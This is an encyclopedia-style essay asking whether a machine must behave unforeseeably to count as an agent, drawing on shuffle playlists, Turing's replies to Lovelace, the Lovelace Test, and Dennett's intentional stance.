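# Must a machine's behaviour be unforeseeable for the machine to count as an agent?

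## What it means for a machine's behaviour to be foreseeable

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, rather than merely undergo events or pass them on. Most people grant it to human beings and many animals, but whether machines can have it is disputed. One recurring idea is that a machine that does only what its maker foresaw is a tool, and that it starts to look like an agent when it does something nobody expected. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden observed in *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993) that people commonly associate autonomy with unpredictability. An opposing tradition holds that agents are exactly the things whose behaviour we can predict from their goals. Much of the dispute depends on what "unexpected" means and whose expectations are in question.

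### One playlist and two observers

In August 2004 the owner of an early iPod, Apple's portable music player, wrote on the blog SimpleBits (2004) that the device seemed to be playing its owner rather than the reverse. Its shuffle feature, which plays stored songs in random order, kept playing the band Fugazi, which had two albums on the device, and seldom played artists with five or six. MacTech's *iPod's shuffle feature highlighted* (2004) relayed a newspaper article in which some other owners credited the iPod with a mind of its own. That December the Los Angeles Times' *A jukebox in your pocket* (2004) listed among the year's talking points whether the function could "willfully" choose the worst songs at a barbecue. Stan Ng, who directed iPod marketing at Apple, laughed at such theories and said the order really was random.

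Engineers at the streaming service Spotify later had the same exchange with their listeners. Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014) recounts complaints that the shuffle played several songs by one artist close together. The engineers were using a standard method that makes every possible order of a playlist equally likely, and many of those orders contain such runs. Listeners took the runs as a sign of preference, although the method was working as intended.

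*Does Your iPod Really Play Favorites?* (Froelich, Duckworth and Culhane 2009) calculates how often such clusters should occur by chance. The journalist Steven Levy had complained that his player loaded three songs from a single album out of a library of some 3,000. The paper models a library of 250 albums with twelve songs each, from which the device picks 120 songs at random. The chance of getting three or more songs from an album named in advance is about 1%, but the chance of getting three or more from at least one album is about 94%. Levy had in effect reacted to the second event as if it were the first. Froelich, Duckworth and Culhane also tested their own iPods and found no evidence of favouritism.

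*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) comes close to implying that the iPod was an agent for its owner but not for its programmer. It starts from ordinary usage, in which nobody counts a sunrise as an action because we understand the mechanism and can predict it. On this proposal, an action requires an observer and a mechanism that exceeds the observer's capacity to resolve it. Romans who did not understand lightning saw it as the act of a god, and Lucretius criticised them for it.

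The Roman case seems to be evidence against the proposal as much as for it. Lucretius thought that there had never been an agent in the sky, not that he was removing one by explaining the weather. If agency varied with the observer, Apple could have ended the iPod's agency by publishing its code, without changing any device. It is less strange to say that the owner and the programmer differ in their *agency attribution*, the judgment that something is an agent, and that such a judgment can be wrong. The owner's judgment was wrong because the shuffle had no aim that playing more Fugazi would have served.

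People also make the opposite mistake and overlook agency, because the cues they use to recognise an agent can differ from the features that make something one. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook considers a program trained to choose videos that maximise users' watching time. It pursues that objective flexibly and learns what keeps each viewer watching. But it lacks a body and never moves of its own accord, which are two of the cues people rely on, so Crook expects users not to notice that it is agent-like.

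### Acting, and acting alone

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong separates the question of whether a system is an agent from the question of whether a given piece of its behaviour is something it did or something that happened to it. Discussions of surprising machines tend to merge the two. A person who raises a hand in greeting acts, but if a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the hand rise, the person does not act, despite still being an agent. For machines, Wong contrasts an output that a system reaches through learning with one caused by a glitch in the circuit, but adds that this contrast does not yet show the learned output to be active in any substantial sense. The glitch may well be more surprising than the learned output, so surprise is a poor guide to whether the behaviour is something the system did.

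"Autonomy" is no clearer than "agency", and writers on machines use it for at least two things. *Operational autonomy* is doing a task without moment-to-moment human direction. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) illustrates it by contrasting a self-driving car, which finds its own route, with a remote-controlled car, which a person must steer throughout. *Self-government* is a stronger condition, which requires the system to shape or endorse the aims and rules on which it acts. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI meets it, because training and programming impose its objectives from outside. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) makes a similar point about a Mars rover, which does astonishing things by itself but does not decide whether or how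 to explore.

Unpredictability is different from both operating without supervision and self-government. A lift runs all day with nobody steering it, and its behaviour is predictable. A person with settled principles may be highly self-governing and, for that reason, easy to predict.

### By whom, from what, and in what detail

A machine's behaviour is *foreseeable* to a person if they could tell in advance what it will do, given their knowledge and resources, and *unpredictable* to them otherwise. The claim that a machine is unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the person, their knowledge and their resources.

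Whether a machine's behaviour is foreseeable depends on the observer. Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) describes how the service's standard shuffle works: a number generator called the Mersenne Twister uses a starting number, the seed, to give each song a value, and the shuffle sorts the songs by value. Spotify calls the resulting sequence "completely unpredictable". That is true for a listener, but the generator is a fixed calculation, so anyone who had the seed and the code could work out the whole list before the first song played. An ideal observer, who knows a machine's complete state and inputs and can compute without limit, could do the same for any deterministic machine. If agency required behaviour that even this observer could not foresee, no deterministic machine would be an agent, however capable it was. If behaviour only had to be unforeseeable to the user, a machine could qualify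 merely because its user paid it little attention. A plausible condition has to specify an observer between these two, usually the programmer.

Whether a machine's behaviour is foreseeable depends on the observer's ability as well as their information. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that no person could accurately predict all the decisions of a system more intelligent than any human. Anyone who could predict them all could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system. The argument applies only to observers less capable than the system, and it assumes that predicting decisions takes the same ability as making them.

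Whether behaviour is foreseeable also depends on the knowledge from which the observer predicts. *Design-based prediction* works from how a system is built or programmed, as when an engineer derives a playlist from the seed used to generate it. *Goal-based prediction* works from the goals and information that the observer ascribes to the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the version that treats the system as rational and as having beliefs and desires. The two methods can give very different results for the same machine. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had written its program but did not know which move it would choose at each turn. Yampolskiy notes that they could predict that it would try to win.

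That example already involves the last blank, the level of detail. An observer may be unable to foresee the exact act but able to foresee its general outcome, or the range within which it will fall. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that someone whose cat likes to push things off tables cannot be certain that it will do so today, but knows enough to stop leaving mugs there.

Being predictable in outline and unpredictable in detail does not by itself make something an agent. A commenter in the online discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that this is also true of a fair coin, since we can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads but not how the next one will land. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but the coin and Deep Blue differ in how the outcome comes about. The proportion of heads settles near a half simply because there are many tosses, and no toss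 makes up for earlier ones. Deep Blue's moves depend on what has gone before, so if its opponent plays differently, it replies differently and is still expected to win. Predicting that win requires knowing what the moves are for.

### Randomness, opacity and lack of control

Three other properties are often mistaken for unpredictability. One is *randomness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* begins from the everyday sense of the word, which is happening by chance. Spotify's listeners cannot predict the next song in a shuffled playlist, but once the shuffle's seed is fixed, chance plays no further part in the order.

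*Opacity* is the difficulty of understanding why a system does what it does. The artist and programmer Karl Sims wrote a program that breeds images by making random changes to short pieces of code. According to Boden, Sims could inspect the code behind any image on the screen but often could not explain why it produced that image. Running the same code again would produce the same image, so the output is predictable after the first run, even though it remains just as opaque.

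A person can partly predict a machine's behaviour without having any control over it. In roulette, casinos traditionally take bets for a while after the ball is in motion. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, used a simple physical model to take advantage of this. Friction slows the ball at a roughly constant rate, and on a level table the ball always leaves the rim at about the same speed, so a bettor who times the ball and wheel a few times can estimate where on the wheel the ball will drop, but can't influence it. Their method gave an expected return of at least 18% on a casino-grade wheel, whereas random betting on a European wheel loses 2.7% on average. It is also possible to control a machine's behaviour without foreseeing it in detail. Spotify's newer default shuffle mode generates several random orders and picks the one in which recently played songs come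 latest, so its engineers control the general character of a playlist that none of them has seen.

### Four claims and a rival

The common thought that a surprising machine is an agent could mean any of four things:

1. Unforeseeability is *necessary* for agency: whatever the relevant observer can foresee is not an agent.
2. It is *sufficient*: whatever that observer cannot foresee is one.
3. It is *evidence*: surprising behaviour makes it more likely that a system is an agent, without settling the matter.
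4. It is only a *psychological trigger*: surprise leads people to attribute agency, whether or not there is any.

The proposal about sunrises and lightning is a version of the claim that unforeseeability is necessary for agency, but it specifies a particular observer. Fewer people defend the claim that unforeseeability is sufficient, and the shuffle is already a counterexample to it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) gives another, arguing that if ChatGPT answers the same question differently, that is because its developers deliberately built in random parameters, and the variation is no sign of independent agency. The paper is right about the variation, but it also denies that AI systems have any meaningful agency. That conclusion needs the further premise that intentions set from outside do not count, which has nothing to do with whether anyone can foresee the answers.

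The evidential claim is harder to assess. Surprise is evidence of agency only to the extent that agents surprise observers more often than other things do, and dice, weather and worn-out machinery often surprise people. An unexpected route to an expected end may be a better sign of agency than surprise alone. Alan Turing's remark that machines often surprised him is relevant here, though what he wanted it to prove is a separate question. The trigger claim is only about observers, and could be true even if the other three were false.

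The *rival claim* to the view that agents must be unforeseeable is that agents are distinguished by being predictable from their goals. Someone can hold both views by saying that an agent's exact acts must be unforeseeable from its design, while their general outcome is foreseeable from its goals. The views conflict when a system pursues a goal and its programmer can also foresee every step.

| Device | What a user can foresee | What someone who knows the mechanism can foresee | Does ascribing a goal help? |
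|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | The odds | The likelier part of the wheel, after timing the ball | No |
| Thermostat | A room near the set temperature | Each switch of the heating, given the temperature readings | Yes, though the design predicts as well |
| Faulty printer | Very little | The next misprint, once a technician has traced the fault | No; it fails at what it is for |
| Chess engine | A win against most people | Each move, but in practice only by running the program | Yes |

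The wheel and the printer suggest that unforeseeable behaviour is not sufficient for agency, since both baffle their users without pursuing anything. A chess engine is a popular example, but it meets the conditions of both the necessity claim and the rival claim, so it can't help us choose between them. A thermostat can, because its behaviour is foreseeable to an observer who knows the circuit. For that observer, the necessity claim rules it out as an agent, while the rival claim in its simplest form counts it as one. Many readers will think that a thermostat is too simple to be an agent. A defender of the rival claim can either accept the result or require that the goal predict something that the design does not predict just as easily.

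Different kinds of evidence bear on these claims. A philosophical argument can refute the claim that unforeseeability is necessary or sufficient for agency with a single good counterexample, but it relies on judgments about cases that others may not share, and it cannot show how often surprise and agency occur together. A mathematical measure can quantify exactly how uncertain a specified observer is about a system's behaviour, or how well a goal accounts for that behaviour, but the mathematics cannot establish whether the resulting number measures agency.

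Experiments on human judgment bear most directly on the trigger claim. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants compared a human user with an AI system in scenarios that gave the AI low, medium or high agency. They judged the human to be more of a cause of the outcome when the AI had low agency, and the AI to be more of a cause in the other two scenarios. Such results show what leads people to attribute causation or agency, but not whether any AI is an agent. In work of this sort, "foreseeability" also refers to how well the AI could foresee the outcome, rather than how well anyone could foresee the AI's behaviour.

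Reports from deployed systems show that machines do surprise the people who build and run them, sometimes at a scale no laboratory could arrange. These reports are poor evidence of how often surprises happen, because people report what startled them and forget the rest. Froelich and colleagues make this point about the iPod, where a song with personal meaning that plays early in a shuffle is easier to remember and so seems to come up more often than chance would explain.

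## Surprise as a sign that a machine originates its own acts

The argument that a machine must surprise us to count as an agent grew out of a remark in Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", without mentioning surprise. In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and its use was to make available what they already knew.

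"Originate" can mean two things. People originate an *act* when it comes from them rather than from someone else working through them, even if the act is as ordinary as making tea. They originate an *idea* when the idea is new. Agency depends on originating acts, not ideas, since many agents never produce anything new.

The critics who repeated Lovelace's point a century later were mostly thinking of acts. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot explains in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020) that many thinkers of the 1940s and 1950s understood free will as self-origination, and that sceptics denied the new electronic computers had it. The computing pioneer Douglas Hartree wrote in 1946 that these machines did exactly what their operators told them to do. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected in 1949 that a machine answers only the problems people give it,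 using a method its operator set up beforehand. Neither objection depends on what anyone expects the machine to do. Hartree's would still apply if the operator had forgotten the instructions and was surprised by the result.

### Turing's remarks from 1948 to 1952

In the last section of his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Alan Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has found out the rules of its behaviour.

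Turing proposed a small experiment to illustrate this. A rather poor chess player plays against an opponent in another room, who is either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person working through written rules with a pencil. Turing had tried something similar, and reported that the player may find it quite hard to tell which opponent is which.

The 1948 passage describes what tempts people to imagine intelligence, so on its face it is a version of the trigger claim. It does not say that intelligence requires unpredictability. The observer's ignorance is also not enough, because the behaviour has to look planned, and a roulette wheel's does not.

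Two years later Turing (1950) proposed his test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine by questions alone. In the same paper he took up Lovelace's remark and restated one version of it as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," but conceded that this was largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated carelessly. He expected a critic to object that such surprises came from a creative act of his own and did the machine no credit. Turing thought this objection led back to a general doubt about whether behaviour can ever show thought, which he believed he had already answered.

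The concession is damaging because anyone who adds up a column of figures carelessly can be surprised by a pocket calculator, and the surprise shows only that the calculator adds correctly. Turing gave his more serious reply later, when he discussed learning machines, which begin simple, like a child, and change through training. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often know little about what is going on inside it, though still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

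Turing gave this reply most clearly in a 1951 radio broadcast. He said that a machine can certainly do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but that we need not know the consequences of our orders when we give them. If a program leads the machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, and that the originality did not come entirely from its programmers. He compared this to a teacher's pleasure when a pupil does something nobody had explicitly taught.

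Turing found a real gap in Lovelace's argument, since knowing how to give a machine instructions is different from knowing what it will do when it follows them. But this shows only that the programmer did not have the result in mind. An avalanche is not an agent just because the hiker whose shout set it off did not have it in mind.

Turing did not think that a random element could make a machine the originator of its acts. He noted that people sometimes say that a computer with such an element has free will, but he would not say so himself. Proudfoot suggests the reason is that a machine whose behaviour depends on a roulette wheel could have acted differently only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped elsewhere. Turing also observed that a machine could look partly random without using chance, by taking its choices from the digits of π, and he had written a small program whose replies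 he defied anyone to predict.

In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing turned from prediction to understanding. He said that as soon as we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard what it does as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" instead of thinking. This might tempt us, he said, to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. Making a thinking machine would then mean making one that does interesting things without our quite understanding how. Turing put this tentatively, and he was talking about brains as well as machines. The definition would imply that people stop thinking once a neuroscientist understands their brains well enough.

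### Proudfoot's reading and the educator who learns too much

Proudfoot thinks these remarks form a theory. On her reading, Turing treated intelligence and free will as *response-dependent* concepts, meaning that whether they apply to a thing depends partly on how observers respond to it. Colour is a standard example. On a response-dependent account, something is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions.

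A theory of this kind has to specify who counts as a normal observer. Proudfoot finds Turing's answer in his plan to have a learning machine trained by a highly competent schoolmaster who was forbidden to know its inner workings in detail. From this she derives the criterion that a computer is the ultimate origin of its actions, or has free will, if, in the actual world, it appears so to average educators while they are teaching it to generalise from experience. "Average" means only that the educators lack detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. The criterion is a sufficient condition, so a machine that fails it might still have free will.

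The philosopher Jack Copeland reads Turing differently. He takes Turing to hold that a deterministic machine could convincingly imitate a brain that has free will. Proudfoot replies that if free will is response-dependent, a machine's appearing free in the right conditions is no more a sham than a red object's colour is, even though the object's particles have no colour.

Suppose an educator trains a machine for a year, and it surprises her so often that she concludes it originates its own acts. Then she reads the design documents and finds that she can derive every move that surprised her. Turing's remarks of 1948 and 1952 suggest that her impression will fade. On Proudfoot's criterion, however, the machine need not have lost its agency. The educator is no longer the kind of observer whose response counts, much as someone who puts on tinted glasses is no longer a good judge of colour. The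 criterion therefore avoids the absurd result that Apple could have ended the iPod's agency by explaining how shuffle works.

But if every educator has read the design documents, no average educators remain, and the criterion can no longer be applied. Proudfoot could instead ask how the machine *would* appear to an educator who had not read them. The theory would then replace everyone's actual opinion with that of an imaginary person who knows less.

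This is an odd way to choose a judge, because it discounts the educator for having learned something true, while we discount the person in tinted glasses because the glasses hide differences between colours. A defender could reply that a joke is still funny even if a comedian who has analysed it may no longer laugh, because being funny is a matter of amusing audiences who hear it fresh. If originating an act is also a matter of its effect on an audience, then Proudfoot's choice of judge is reasonable. But Hartree and Jefferson were asking where a machine's behaviour comes from, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching.

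Proudfoot allows that perhaps only machines with certain observer-independent properties will produce the right response in educators. If so, the educators' surprise could be evidence of those properties. We could also look for the properties directly, and a well-informed educator would be better able to find them than an ignorant one.

### The epistemic-limitation condition

Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, attributes to Turing a different thesis, which Abramson thinks earlier commentators had missed. Under this *epistemic-limitation condition*, a machine that thinks must act in ways unforeseen by its creator, or by anyone with access to the creator's resources. Abramson's condition is about thinking, but applied to agency it would require that the programmer be unable to foresee the machine's behaviour. Proudfoot's criterion is instead a sufficient condition,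 and its judge is ignorant rather than well informed.

Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, uses an example to explain why the judge has to be well informed. A programmer who used to be a composer writes an algorithm that outputs symphonies she composed years ago, tells nobody how it works, and dies as the computer is switched on. Nobody alive can predict the next symphony, but it would be absurd to say that the computer originated it. The machine therefore has to be unpredictable even to someone who has the program, not just to people who have never seen it.

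Abramson cites Turing's mathematical work of 1936, which implies, on a widely accepted assumption about what computation is, that some computers will always be unpredictable even to people who know how they work. In practice, programmers with a complete printout of a computer's internal state may also be unable to say in general terms what the program is doing, which is why debugging is hard.

Abramson also has to explain how Turing could treat passing his test as sufficient for thinking while requiring a further condition. He answers that Turing made an empirical prediction that any machine able to pass the test would also meet this condition, because no machine could pass with only replies prepared in advance.

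There is less textual evidence that Turing strictly required unforeseen behaviour than that he cared about it. In the 1951 broadcast he described when he would be inclined to credit a machine, which leaves open whether he would ever credit a predictable one. His 1952 remark depends on a definition that he said one might be "tempted" to adopt. The passage that looks most like a requirement is from another talk of about 1951, in which he called it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's training so that it automatically took on a structure the trainer had intended, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. But the natural objection to the hidden man is that he is doing the work. Likewise, the trainer who cheats has put the answer in, and his foresight matters because it let him do so.

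Abramson also states the condition in two ways that are not equivalent. He introduces it as a requirement of unpredictability, but later says it refers to the lack of understanding that remains after one has seen the program. Karl Sims's image-breeding program is opaque but repeatable, so whether it meets the condition depends on which formulation we use.

### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci avoided that ambiguity in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) by making explanation the criterion. They thought that Turing's test rewarded trickery, since people who build programs for it know perfectly well that they are only fooling the judges. Their alternative examines the relation between an artificial system, something it produces, and the person who designed it. The system passes if it meets these conditions:

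1. It produces something, such as a story, a piece of music or a new program, that its designer did not engineer it to produce.
2. The output is not a hardware fluke, but results from processes that the system can repeat.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot account for how the system produced it.

According to Vice, these conditions are meant to test for genuine origination while leaving the designers no room for manipulation. A case quoted in the blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* shows why flukes are excluded. A robot on a car assembly line attaches a spare tyre to the bumper instead of leaving it for the boot, because of either a low-level hardware error or a bug that programmers introduced by accident. Some designers see the result and take it as the first step towards a new kind of car. Nobody would say that the robot had originated the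 car, even though the tyre's placement surprised everyone and turned out to be valuable.

The ban on flukes excludes the hardware error but not the bug, because a bug can produce the same mistake every time. The condition about explanation excludes the bug, since the programmers can trace the mistake to a faulty line of code. The robot therefore fails, even though the mistake surprised them. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article on Bringsjord's views, accordingly has the subheading "Surprising results do not equate to creativity."

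A machine can pass the Lovelace Test without surprising anyone. The developers of a chatbot may expect it to write a competent sonnet about the sea and still be unable to explain how it chose the words. If an explanation must be one a person can follow, a large trained network might pass with ordinary work. But if a complete record of the calculation counts as an explanation, hardly any digital computer could ever pass. *The Lovelace Test Responds* suggests that the test may be impossible to pass as originally designed. According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that the test has no clear or measurable parameters. He proposed a successor, Lovelace 2.0, in which evaluators set constraints for a creative task and do not have to judge whether the result is surprising.

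The Lovelace Test also faces a sharper version of the problem that Proudfoot's criterion has when the educator reads the design documents. A designer who can't explain a sonnet the system produced today may be able to explain it next year. The system would then pass one year and fail the next, even though neither it nor the process that produced the sonnet had changed. It is hard to see how the designer's later understanding could affect whether the sonnet came from the machine.

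### Delacroix's objection, and what Turing could say

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, rejects Turing's first step, which was to translate Lovelace's point into a claim about surprise. She argues that being able to surprise someone is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. A rainbow can surprise us without originating anything, and so can a performer who exactly follows someone else's instructions for startling an audience. Conversely, a friend may produce an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows how good she is.

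Delacroix also distinguishes *trivial* surprises from *non-trivial* ones. Trivial surprises are mere failures of prediction, which happen constantly because people can store and process only so much information. The surprises that came from Turing's hurried calculations are of this kind. Non-trivial surprises make us question our understanding of ourselves or of the world. Delacroix separately classifies surprises by who produces them. Some come entirely from the observer's interpretation, while others are *co-produced*, meaning that they arise partly from someone's effort to be original.

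Delacroix illustrates this with a machine-learning system that predicts how atoms arrange themselves in crystals. It might find a structure that leads scientists to abandon a hypothesis, which would be a non-trivial surprise. She still denies that the system originates anything, because it searches among structures that the equations of quantum mechanics already allow, and it is the scientists who see what the result means. She says the same of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On her view, only surprises that are non-trivial and co-produced bear on whether machines think. To produce them, a machine would need *creative autonomy*, the ability to question and change the rules it has been given. It would also need to understand its audience's expectations well enough to challenge them while remaining intelligible.

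Her counterexamples succeed, but the argument about crystals would also count against the originality of a mathematician's theorem, since the axioms already allow it. Her alternative is a standard for originating ideas, and it is far too demanding for agency. Delacroix says a pupil who has mastered long division has operational autonomy at it. He questions no rules and his answers surprise nobody, yet he is plainly doing the division himself.

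Turing could answer some of this by pointing to two words he used, "interesting" and "learning". In 1951 he offered to credit a machine only with unforeseen results that were also interesting. This condition excludes misprints and most arithmetical slips but not the rainbow, and it makes the verdict depend on the observer's tastes as well as their ignorance. Delacroix notes that Turing said little about what makes a result interesting and relied mostly on the observer's failure to anticipate it.

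Learning is a better reason than surprise to credit a machine with its acts, because it does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. It also rules out a rainbow, which has no history of training, and the dead composer's computer, which only reproduces what she put into it. In 1947 Turing imagined a machine whose instructions had changed beyond recognition as it ran, and compared it to a pupil who had learned much from a master but "added much more by his own work".

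Fung (2025), in *Against Machine Originality*, a student essay, replies that what a machine learns still derives from data, training methods and feedback that people chose. He acknowledges that children also learn from material that adults select, but argues that they can revise their own goals and interests, while a system such as ChatGPT cannot. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, gives a reason to be careful with the first part of this argument. People also form new norms out of ones they have inherited, so dependence on earlier material cannot by itself rule out autonomy. The second part is stronger, but it concerns who sets the machine's goals. Since a programmer could set those goals and still be surprised by what the machine does, or leave them open and still predict them all, the second part does not show whether an agent's behaviour must be unforeseeable.

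Turing needs surprise less as he relies more on learning. Suppose two teachers train the same machine together, and the shrewder one foresees a move that astonishes the other. The difference in their foresight doesn't change how much the machine has learned. Turing's own comments on pupils support this. In 1948 he wrote that a teacher would be pleased when his methods succeeded, but would not claim the pupil's results unless he had communicated them. By that standard, a teacher can claim a result only if he supplied it, and he can foresee a result without supplying it.

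This amounts to a *source condition*, the requirement that behaviour come from the system itself in the right way, whether or not anyone can foresee it. Surprise is still modest evidence of this, because a teacher who is astonished by an answer probably did not supply it. But the evidence is fallible, since the teacher may have supplied the answer and forgotten, and it does not rule out causes such as a loose wire.

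### "Agency is bugs and uncertainty"

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, goes further than Turing's 1948 remark about the temptation to imagine intelligence. It conjectures that in many cases agency itself is a manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict what the agent does. When a program misbehaves, its user often feels that a hostile mind is at work and may swear at the computer or even hit it, while the programmer who wrote the code sees a bug and sets about fixing or documenting it. Video game characters likewise seem less like agents as a player learns to predict them. Human beings would be mere automatons to Omega, the near-perfect predictor in a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem.

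This is a plausible account of what people feel, and the author admits to taking especially nasty bugs personally. But the author's own examples count against it as an account of agency. A nurse told the author that nurses learn to avoid getting upset by treating difficult patients less as agents than as algorithms in need of debugging. That may be good advice, but the patients are still agents when the nurse follows it.

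Several commenters objected that dice, coins and the weather are unpredictable but do not seem like agents to most people. The author had partly anticipated this. Expecting something to behave randomly is still a prediction, and the post is about cases where an observer cannot make any useful prediction. One commenter suggested that the feeling of agency comes from not understanding something, rather than from being unable to predict it. We understand coins well enough, even though we can't predict the next toss. Turing made the same shift from prediction to understanding between 1950 and 1952.

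Other commenters questioned whether predictability makes anything look less like an agent. One had played the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Brawl* competitively and could beat his friends almost mechanically because he knew how they would react. Then the best player in his state showed him that he had fixed habits too and told him that he played like a robot. Another commenter replied that the friends seemed robotic because they were predictably *wrong*, not simply because they were predictable. An expert who could foresee a player's moves because they were good would be unlikely to call that player a robot. The same commenter had written a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food, and he credited it with a limited kind of agency even though he knew exactly how it worked.

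Another commenter pointed out that the post shifts between agency, intelligence and personhood, which is probably its main weakness. A player whose moves are easy to guess may seem stupid, but is still choosing moves. If so, the fact that we lose respect for something when it becomes predictable is not evidence that it has stopped being an agent.

The author replied to one critic that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency. This makes the position consistent, but it brings back the iPod problem, since a person could stop being an agent without changing. As another commenter put it, knowing how humans work doesn't mean they stop behaving as agents.

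The post suggests that if you kept failing to predict a tornado's path and kept finding yourself in it, you would feel that the tornado was coming after you. A commenter replied that a tornado will not follow anyone around by chance, so if one kept following a person who was trying to escape, that would be real evidence of purpose. The author objected that the person's own movements might be disturbing the air and drawing the tornado along. The commenter thought this far-fetched and argued that following shows purpose only when the follower spends energy to keep up. A dog does this when it follows its master, but a bumper sticker following a car and iron filings following a magnet do not. A tornado that really pursued someone would in one respect be easier to predict than an ordinary one, because it would go wherever the person went.

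## Agents as things predicted from their goals

The intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour from what it wants and what it knows. If a tornado really did pursue people, for example, the best way to forecast its path would be to ask where its victim was going. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and claims that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this method can predict "reliably and voluminously". Dennett writes about believers, but his method starts by treating the thing as a rational agent that acts to further its goals, so the claim can naturally be read as an account of agents too. On that reading, a machine would count as an agent because we can predict it in this way, which is almost the opposite of requiring that it surprise us.

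### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. In the *physical stance*, the player finds out the machine's exact physical state and applies the laws of nature. In the *design stance*, the player ignores the physics, assumes the machine works as its makers intended, and follows the instructions in its program. In the *intentional stance*, the player also assumes the program is good at chess, and works out which move would be most rational given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has.

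Each extra assumption gives the prediction another way to fail. A loose wire can defeat predictions from both the design stance and the intentional stance, and a weakness in the program can also defeat those from the intentional stance. Only the physical stance can predict a breakdown, for example when someone notices that the computer is full of flood water. People take the riskier stances because the safer ones are often impractical. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat them rather like intelligent human players.

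Predicting from goals also works better when circumstances change. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to earn food by walking exactly four steps to a bar and pushing it with its nose. An experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away, so that four steps no longer reach it. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food and expects the bar to provide it will predict a fifth step, even though the mouse never took one in training.

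On this view, unpredictability can make something seem less like an agent. Dennett notes that when we repeatedly fail to predict a person from their reasons, we may look for patterns in their responses instead, as an asylum attendant might with an obsessively contrary patient. The nurses in the LessWrong post on bugs and uncertainty made the same switch. According to the post, patients seem less like agents once we can predict them, but on Dennett's account the nurses switched because they could no longer predict the patients from their reasons.

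The definition excludes some things whose behaviour the intentional stance correctly predicts. Dennett's example is a lectern that is said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. The stance correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett excludes it because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. He includes the thermostat, though only as the most minimal case. Its "beliefs" are hardly about heat, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank. Dennett thinks that a machine's beliefs become more definite as it gains more ways of sensing the world and acting on it, and that there is no single point at which real belief begins.

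### Unforeseen moves and a foreseen win

Suppose a programmer watches her chess engine play a visitor, and the engine has 37 legal moves. That number comes from an example in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the programmer knew only the rules, she could only give each move a 1 in 37 chance. But she knows the engine is trying to win, and Dennett estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen moves are worth considering. If there are six such moves and she can't choose between them, her chance of predicting the engine's move rises to 1 in 6.

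She will still usually be wrong about the move but, like Deep Blue's developers, she can be much more confident about the result. Her prediction of the result doesn't depend on which of the six moves the engine picks, because a long run of strong moves usually beats a weak player.

Sometimes the engine has only one good move, and the programmer can predict it. If the visitor takes the engine's queen and the engine can safely take the visitor's queen in return, everyone in the room knows it will. It would be strange to say that the engine acts when it makes its other moves but not when it makes this one. Someone who thinks agency requires unforeseen behaviour would have to apply the requirement to the whole game rather than to each move.

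In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could see. His belief that Kasparov is better is therefore a prediction only about how the game will end.

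He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He would predict the same if the friend's house were somewhere else and every turn were different. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

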